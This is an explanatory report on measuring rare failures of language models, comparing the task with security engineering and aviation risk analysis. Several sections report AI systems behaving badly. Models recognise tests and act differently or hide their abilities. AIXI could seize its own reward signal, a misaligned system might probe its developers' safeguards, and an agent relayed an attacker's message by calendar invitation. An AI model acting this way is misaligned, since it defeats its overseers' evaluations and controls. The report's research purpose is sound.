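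A leaderboard with a shared test and a fixed score ended much of the self-deception about image defences, as Wayne's shared tests had done for speech recognition, because the organisers chose attacks that the defences' designers had left out. The self-deception returned when people treated these fixed attacks as a complete substitute for a determined opponent. AutoAttack's creators had warned against this, describing their attacks as a complement to attacks designed for each new defence.

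Skill at this kind of research may also transfer poorly to judging catastrophic risks. The standard problem limits an attacker to tiny changes in pixels, a restriction that few real attackers face, and it scores a harmless mistake the same as a deadly one. Carlini remarked that his own favourite example, a cat that a classifier mistakes for guacamole, threatens nobody. Researchers can therefore spend a career on worst cases in this sense without having to estimate how much harm a failure would do or how likely it is outside the laboratory.

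## Estimating the rate of rare failures in language models

Rare failures matter more for language models than for most software because people send them so many queries. If a model gives one harmful answer per million queries, the expected number of harmful answers in a million queries is one. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in a million queries would give about a thousand a day at a billion queries a day, but a test of 1,000 queries would have a 99.9% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 million answers without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

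Several research groups have tried to estimate rare failure rates from fewer samples by using information that a pass-or-fail test discards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. Researchers who can read these probabilities can see how close a model came to a harmful answer even when it gave a safe one.

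### Checking the methods on very small models

Estimates of very rare events are hard to check because the true rate is usually unknown. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by using models with only one, two or four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and counted how often it chose each token. They then picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and tested whether various methods could estimate those rates from 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not have found the token at all.

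Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that made the rare token likely, sampled those more often, and corrected for the oversampling. Like red-teaming, this works only if the search finds some inputs that trigger the failure. They also tried what they call activation extrapolation, which needs no such inputs. It uses the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often that activity would reach a state that produces the token. One version splits each recorded state into two parts, assumes the parts vary independently, and combines every first part with every second part, so n runs yield n² artificial states.

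Wu and Hilton think this approach is worth pursuing even though it was less accurate. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. It is infeasible to find an input that leads to a chosen output, but we can still estimate how likely that output is by treating the function as random. A dangerous behaviour could likewise have a trigger that no tester finds.

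Two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which could falsely reassure a developer, just as a test that finds no failures could. The method that assumes independence tended to overestimate. Their own method repeatedly selects the internal states that come closest to producing the token and generates variations on them. This breaks a one-in-a-million event into, for example, six successive events that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method was usually more accurate when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate could perform better.

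### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models and studied harmful sentences instead of single tokens. They focused on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same query might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. A test that takes one answer per query would almost certainly record a pass.

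The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

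The result is a forecast of the worst-query risk, meaning the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 0.01% and the tenth highest is 0.0001%. If the fitted line passes through both points, it gives these forecasts:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 0.0001% | −2.63 |
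| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | −1.41 |

No query in the test produces a harmful answer more than 0.01% of the time, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to do so about 1.7% of the time. This forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest observed probability had been 0.03%, a line through the two points would have given 6% instead.

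The straight line comes from extreme value theory, where one of the three standard tail shapes becomes straight when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues expected that shape partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so only experiments can show whether it fits.

The researchers tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and had a model write 100,000 queries for each. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close.

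Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72% of them were off by no more than a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit to all the test queries, which Jones and colleagues used as a comparison. Ordinary queries largely determine the log-normal fit because there are so many of them, whereas the ten-point line excludes them. A developer who extrapolates from typical queries would therefore often underestimate the risk from the worst ones. This is a statistical version of the mistake that practitioners make according to the habituation claim, but the result doesn't show that they make it.

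Small risks can also add up without any single query looking dangerous. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the aggregate risk is again about 63%.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a query in the larger set did. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions as its instructions varied. The ten-point line beat the log-normal fit on individual questions, but the two performed about equally well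 on measures that combined ten questions.

The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would be a millionfold increase from a test of 1,000. Their experiments can't show whether the trend stays linear that far.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring elicitation probabilities requires a lot of computation when harmful answers are rare and can take many forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first examined how much a test can miss when it uses only one answer per request. They gave five freely available models 313 harmful requests, without tricks for getting round safeguards. For each request, they generated one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled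 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232, or 74% of the harmful requests. A request counted if one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so 74% is not the rate at which the model answers harmful requests in ordinary use.

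Mistakes by the judge, a language model that decided which answers were harmful, could also have raised these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. But the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. If its false alarm rate is the same for every model, that rate is at most about one in 50,000, which is too low to explain most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B.

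Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight according to how likely the original model was to produce it. For k sampled answers x₁ to xₖ to a request, the estimate is

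risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of these answers. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 answers, the unsafe version would give about 250 harmful ones, while the original model would have a 95% chance of giving none.

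The two versions must be able to fail in the same ways. If the original model has a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, so this comparison does not check the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

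Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million for a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the most dangerous rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when other people ask for the same thing in different words.

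Risk estimates for many wordings of a question are more useful than an estimate for one. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original questions probably appeared in both parts.

### Judges, long tasks and changing users

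These methods depend on a judge that reliably recognises harm, and this becomes harder as failures become rarer. If a model fails once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure. A judge can also miss harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

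Current estimates also measure how often single answers fail. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that more worrying behaviours probably involve long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world, such as carrying out a plan. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious error at each step and takes 1,000 steps per task, about 9.5% of its tasks will contain at least one. Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that are each acceptable. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI argues that developers need to consider where a whole sequence of actions is leading, and that tests should match real use in length as well as content.

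Angell and colleagues suggest extending their formula to conversations by simulating the user's replies and multiplying the ratios p/q from each turn. Small differences between the two versions would then compound. A factor of two at each of 20 turns multiplies to about a million, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate.

Forecasts of deployment risk also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only increases in the number of queries. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI, proposes simulating real use to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. This could bring the test distribution closer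 to the real one, but the paper still describes traditional stress tests as crucial for tail risks.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, undermines even a test set that covers the right subjects. If the model behaves differently when it notices signs of a test, its failure rate in the test no longer estimates its failure rate in use. Suppose it recognises 90% of test items and never fails on those. If it passes all 30,000 items in a test, only 3,000 of them provide evidence about real use, and the tester usually won't know which ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

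The error can go in either direction. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also hide its abilities when they are being tested.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. According to Li and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1.

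Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They also chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one can work badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's earlier models. These within-study comparisons are better evidence of a rising trend than the difference between the two studies' top scores, since the studies used different transcripts and questions.

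The scores depend partly on where the examples of real use come from. Every model tested for this effect rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Replacing the last few messages with new ones did not remove the effect, so it could also affect realistic tests that developers build by replaying old conversations with a new model.

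Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. A model reading a finished transcript may also have more clues than one in the middle of a task.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its unprompted remarks give only a lower limit on how often it does so. Li and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

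Other researchers look for awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. That alone is weak evidence of awareness, because the classifier might be detecting a difference in subject or format. Stronger evidence comes from studies, cited by Li and colleagues, in which strengthening or suppressing the patterns associated with awareness changed the models' behaviour in safety tests.

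Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already affected published results from tests that judge alignment by behaviour. This awareness probably matters less for the dangerous questions that Jones and colleagues studied, because an attacker may type the same sentence as a tester, and the model then cannot tell them apart. An agent in a simulated office or computer network has many more clues of a test, such as implausible names or files that nobody seems to use. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for long tasks, where the methods for estimating rare failures are also least developed.

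Wu and Hilton propose a way to detect models that behave well only in tests. A developer would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in use, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that distribution. The model could not avoid detection by recognising typical tests, because the distribution would also include inputs indistinguishable from real use. Those inputs might be extremely rare, so the developer would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

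## How security engineers reason about failure, and whether it carries over to AI

Computer security engineers plan for failures that someone causes on purpose. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes most programmers as working with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. An attacker who controls a network turns it into Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

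Anderson and Needham describe how one of Britain's largest banks kept its cash machines working while its mainframes were busy overnight. It wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines a key to check it. A criminal with a card encoder discovered that he could change the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. The encryption worked, but nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A test of a million honest withdrawals would have missed the flaw, because honest customers don't rewrite their cards.

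*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) is the best-known description of the habit of looking for such openings. Schneier and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send to the manufacturer, which would mail them the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security requires thinking about how to make them fail. He thinks many voting machines and medical devices are insecure because their designers were too busy getting them to work. Those designers were not chasing benchmark scores, so machine learning researchers could have the same blind spot for reasons other than benchmarks.

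Several readers replied that good engineers study failure too. One suggested that engineers ask what a flood or lightning strike would do, while security professionals ask the same about an intelligent opponent. He added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than sabotage.

### Working habits

Security engineers start with a threat model, a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can do. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a short exchange of messages by which two computers could confirm each other's identity. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found that if Alice contacted a dishonest participant, Charlie, he could relay her messages to Bob and pose as her. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two chess grandmasters by post and passing each one's moves to the other. Paulson (2022)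 writes in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the criticism annoyed Needham. The 1978 paper had assumed an intruder who could read, alter and replay messages but was not a recognised participant. Lowe's attack requires a dishonest participant, so it does not show that the protocol was insecure under its original threat model.

Engineers also assume that the attacker knows the design. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a design is slow and expensive. A benchmark instead depends on keeping its answers secret, since its score means little once developers have seen them.

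Security engineers trust a design only after outsiders have tried to break it. Arbital quotes Philip Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP. As a student he invented a cipher he thought no intelligence agency could crack, and years later he found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise. A design with a mathematical proof still needs to be tested by outsiders. When NIST, the US standards institute, held a competition for a new encryption standard, one entry called DFC came with a proof that it resisted certain attacks. *Status Report on the First Round* describes how other researchers attacked weakened versions of DFC with methods the proof did not cover. The proofs behind certified defences for image classifiers also cover only certain attacks.

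Finally, engineers treat a small flaw as a sign of larger ones. Some companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received those replies, including bank statements and details of military sites in Iraq. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls such oddities "harmless failures" and recommends fixing them even when nobody can see how they would cause harm. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that could crash the system as a security hole, because a crash proves that they misunderstood their own code. If such a bug caused one failure on a benchmark of 10,000 items, it would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

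### A password system judged in two ways

Suppose a website tests its login page on ordinary traffic and finds that it handles 99.99% of attempts correctly. The site also calculates that a random string of eight lowercase letters has a one in 209 billion chance of matching a given password of the same form. Neither of these reassuring results describes what an attacker would do.

An attacker tries likely passwords first. If 0.5% of a site's million users have chosen "password", trying that one word on every account opens 5,000 of them. A rule that locks an account after three wrong guesses would not stop this, because the attacker makes only one guess per account.

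The attacker might also copy the site's disk. The damage then depends on how the site stores its passwords:

| Storage method | What the attacker can do with the disk |
|---|---|
| Plain text in a protected folder | Read every password |
| Encrypted, with the key elsewhere on the disk | Find the key, then read every password |
| Hashed | Test each guess against all accounts at once |
| Salted and hashed | Test each guess against one account at a time |

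A hash is a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The site stores only the hash of each password, and at each login it hashes what the user types and compares the two. A salt is a random string, different for each account, that the site adds to the password before hashing. Without salts, an attacker can test ten million common passwords against a million accounts by calculating ten million hashes, but with salts the attacker has to repeat those calculations for each account, which takes ten trillion hashes.

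All four methods would get the same score on the login test, because they treat honest users identically.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, Yudkowsky uses password storage to distinguish two skills. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attack and blocks it, for example by encrypting the password file and hiding the key. A programmer with the full security mindset is uneasy about assuming that nobody can read the disk, so they store password hashes, which protect most users even if somebody reads it.

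Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little security, because an attacker who can read one part of the disk can probably read the rest. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with independently written programs. Extra complexity can even weaken a system. Arbital gives the example of Germany's Enigma cipher machine. Its designers added a component that scrambled each letter further but also prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers.

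Yudkowsky advises designers to write down the argument for why a system is safe, rest it on as few assumptions as possible, and keep other defences in reserve. He does not claim that anyone can remove every assumption. He believes the deeper skill is rare and that many people may be unable to learn it, though he bases this on experience rather than data. Some readers suspect that the two skills differ only in degree.

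The dialogue also explains why passing random tests is weak evidence that a program can withstand an attacker. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them cause a failure, a tester who tries a billion random inputs a second will not find one before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that the important difference between the two is that the attacker searches for unusual outcomes, and that such a search matters even if the searcher isn't hostile.

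He therefore thinks the lesson applies to advanced AI, which would also search for effective ways to reach its goals. AIXI, a theoretical design for a very general AI, maximises a reward signal that its inventor, Marcus Hutter, expected programmers to control. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. The system's own search leads to this failure, without any outside attacker.

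In another case, someone told Yudkowsky that an AI was unlikely to become much more powerful overnight. He replied that safety shouldn't depend on that guess. He proposed that developers make the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer approves. They could also let it use only approved methods, instead of forbidding the ones they know to be dangerous. Forbidding particular methods is a weak defence, as Owiredu-Ashley found when an agent without email sent the attacker's message by calendar invitation. Yudkowsky's proposals also rest on assumptions, including that the measurement works and that the AI does not interfere with it. He accepts that these safeguards could fail, but prefers that risk to a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

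### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope argues that most fields are unlike computer security. He takes the difficulty most people have with the security mindset as evidence, since it would be more familiar if it helped in many kinds of work.

He regards machine learning as unusually different because neural networks tolerate changes that would break ordinary programs. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or double the model's size without redesigning anything else. In a conventional program, changing the order of two steps can be disastrous. For example, a website that adds salt to passwords after hashing them, instead of before, loses nearly all the benefit of the salt.

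Pope also argues that a training process is not an adversary. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, attackers will soon learn to use the 1% that get through. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training process will not adapt to defeat the method. He adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

One critic replied that parents do childproof their homes, and that the adversary to worry about is the program that training finds, not the training process. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and that program may look for weaknesses in its developers' safeguards. Whether it does depends largely on the scoring rule and the data, so developers need the security mindset when choosing them. Pope agreed in part, saying that if developers created a misaligned AI, it would be "thinking back" at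 them and the security mindset would then be appropriate.

Pope still held that research should concentrate on avoiding such a system, and that the field had made enormous progress. He cited work on the language model RoBERTa, in which more training on general text made the model less likely to rely on superficial shortcuts when it later learned from a few ambiguous examples. He and the critic still disagree about how often training produces a misaligned system, and neither gave a measurement that could settle it. The critic thinks that most combinations of scoring rule and data that produce a capable AI would produce a misaligned one, while Pope is more optimistic.

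### What the two sides have shown

Neural networks' tolerance of swapped layers is good evidence that intuitions about fragile programs can mislead people about training. It is weaker evidence about safety under attack, because swapping layers is an arbitrary change. Networks can withstand arbitrary changes and still be vulnerable to changes chosen to cause errors, as Szegedy and colleagues found with image classifiers.

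The Go program KataGo trained without an outside attacker and still had a weakness that an amateur could exploit, which is evidence against relying on a friendly training process. This supports Yudkowsky's view that searching for failures can find ones that ordinary use seldom reveals. It does not show that training tends to create systems with harmful goals, a claim Pope doubts.

Pope's 99% example also depends on how bad a failure is. If developers train 50 systems and each has an independent 1% chance of acquiring bad values, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. That may be tolerable if developers can detect and retrain such a system, but much less so if it hides its values and looks for ways around their controls. Part of the dispute does not arise for AI systems already in public use, because people who try to get past a chatbot's safeguards are adversaries in the ordinary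 sense. Developers need a threat model to defend against them, whatever they believe about future AI.

### Claims of insecurity that nothing can refute

A successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation proves that it is secure, because an attack may still come. Herley (2016) concludes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nothing can refute the claim that a defence is necessary, although one attack can refute the claim that it is sufficient. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who insists that short passwords are insecure can answer that the attack hasn't happened yet.

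New attacks therefore give people reasons to add defences, but no event gives them a reason to remove one, so security advice can accumulate until nobody can follow it. Someone with 100 accounts, each with its own random 40-bit password, would have to memorise about 4,525 bits to remember every password and which account it belongs to, equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of pi. Herley found no common password rule that its backers had supported with a testable claim and evidence of better outcomes, though he doesn't conclude that the rules are worthless.

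Experts also struggle to rank such measures. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a talk from the same year, Herley recalls that Schneier first agreed with a proposal to stop hiding passwords as people type them, then wrote a week later that he had probably been wrong.

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference, then comparing people who use it with people who don't. This is hard for rare events. Ship passengers with lifeboats fare no better than those without until a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers may need to follow millions of users for several years.

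The same test applies to warnings about AI. The claim that a sufficiently capable AI will defeat a safeguard resembles one of Herley's examples, a warning about "a sufficiently motivated attacker". If the safeguard holds, its proponent can say the AI was not capable enough. A claim that a particular model will get past a particular safeguard within a week of attempts is more informative because it could turn out to be wrong. Security researchers often support such claims with a working proof of concept. But a warning that no current experiment can refute may still be true, and Herley's argument is no reason to assume the safeguard will hold.

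Records of actual losses can show which threats deserve attention. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed failures in retail banking and found that designers had used the wrong threat model. They had prepared for technical attacks such as codebreaking, but most frauds came from implementation errors and poor management. He could discover this because bank fraud happens often. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* adds that financial companies may reasonably accept steady fraud losses as a small part of their costs, even if a programmer should treat every vulnerability as serious. That policy suits frequent, limited losses but offers little guidance for a loss that a company could not survive. Schneier himself, however, has criticised worst-case thinking when it replaces an assessment of likelihood.

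### Attackers that exist only in papers

Machine learning researchers who study worst cases can also choose the wrong threat model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers defending image classifiers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, whose work had helped start this line of research, co-wrote the paper.

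Gilmer and colleagues ask which real attackers would be limited to tiny changes to a given picture. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video, but the viewers want the stream to work and will put up with obvious changes. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. A defence against invisible changes to pixels does not address either method.

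Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of options for an attacker:

1. Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell.
2. Change a given input in any way that preserves its content.
3. Submit any input that would not look suspicious to a person.
4. Submit any input that contains required content, such as malware that still works.
5. Submit anything at all.

The boxing pirate belongs to the second group. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker wants one particular error or any error, how much the attacker knows about the model, and who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train against them, but a defender who moves first must prepare for methods that nobody has used yet. Many researchers had proposed detectors for altered pictures without settling these questions, and Carlini and a colleague then broke many of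 the detectors with attacks adapted to them.

Gilmer and colleagues do not apply their criticism to all of machine learning. They exempt research on spam, malware and network intrusion, where attackers already existed and researchers had described them realistically. They also accept that small changes to pictures can be worth studying for reasons other than security. Their complaint supports a limited version of the habituation claim, which is that even people working explicitly on worst cases often adopted a convenient shared task and mistook progress on it for security. But some security researchers make a similar mistake. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 12 studies of methods for deriving encryption keys from biological data and found full support for none of the 24 security claims it examined. Most of the studies left the attacker undefined. Several treated passing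 a set of randomness tests as evidence of cryptographic strength, although an output can look random and still be easy for an attacker to reproduce.

### Security benchmarks for AI

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), argues that benchmarks cannot measure the security of an AI system. Security is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, so a model can do well on security tasks without being secure. The institute also cites research at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing any tasks.

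That finding shows that a score can be worthless when someone sets out to cheat. A benchmark can still reveal some insecure systems, as RobustBench did with image defences, but a high score cannot certify that a system is secure.

BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on one common type of bug and on hiring people to break into finished programs. Software companies later began to inspect code, analyse designs for risk and adopt standards based on the security work that companies actually do. BIML recommends a similar approach for AI, including taking more care with the data that models learn from, but does not expect it to produce a single measure of security. To apply Herley's test to these standards, companies would need to find out whether those that follow the standards suffer fewer or less damaging attacks.

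## How aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge rare disasters

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight regularly have to judge the risk of disasters that happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Testing alone would take far too long, so they estimate how often individual parts fail, work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous, and look for anything that could make the parts fail together. These industries have also seriously misjudged some risks.

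### Aviation's one in a billion

The target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, British regulators arrived at it as follows:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the design of aircraft systems, so they allowed Concorde's systems one per 10 million hours.
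3. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than 100 ways.
4. They divided the allowance equally, which left one per billion hours for each way.

The figure therefore rests on a rough estimate and an assumed count. An aircraft with 500 such failure conditions could meet the target for each one and still have five times the total risk that the British intended. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the figure as a forecast of accidents.

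Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

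Each step up in severity cuts the acceptable rate by a factor of 100, whereas an ordinary benchmark would count all four failures equally.

Besides meeting the numerical target, designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They can, however, set aside a failure so implausible that no experienced person would expect it, though they cannot use probabilities to argue this. They can usually also set aside a failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare weather or operating conditions. Separate rules cover certain other failures, such as an engine rotor that breaks apart. Aviation thus mostly applies worst-case reasoning to single failures and probability to combinations of failures.

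### Two channels and a common cause

Engineers analyse combinations of failures with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the component failures that could cause it. If either of two failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small. If the disaster requires both failures, they multiply the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

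Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. On a flight of 2.5 hours, each has a 0.000025 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.000025², or 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. This is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a quarter of the limit for a catastrophic failure.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from overheating in their shared compartment, and that this overheating always disables both channels. The aircraft then loses both about once in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit. A third channel in the same compartment would hardly help, because the heat would disable it too. To meet the limit with two channels, engineers would have to keep shared causes to fewer than about one in 13,000 of each channel's failures.

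In 1989, a fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The crew managed a crash landing in which 112 people died.

The FAA now counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers check each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could all be damaged by one fire, leak or burst tyre. They also check for shared errors in design and maintenance.

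Some hidden failures must also meet a separate limit. One of the FAA's examples pairs a failure that becomes apparent at once with a hidden one that mechanics check for only every 1,000 flight hours. The hidden failure has a 0.4% chance of being present by the time of the check, and the other has a one in 4 million chance of occurring on a given flight. The chance of both together is one in a billion per flight, which is within the numerical limit. The design is still unacceptable, because a hidden failure of this kind may have no more than a 0.1% chance of being present.

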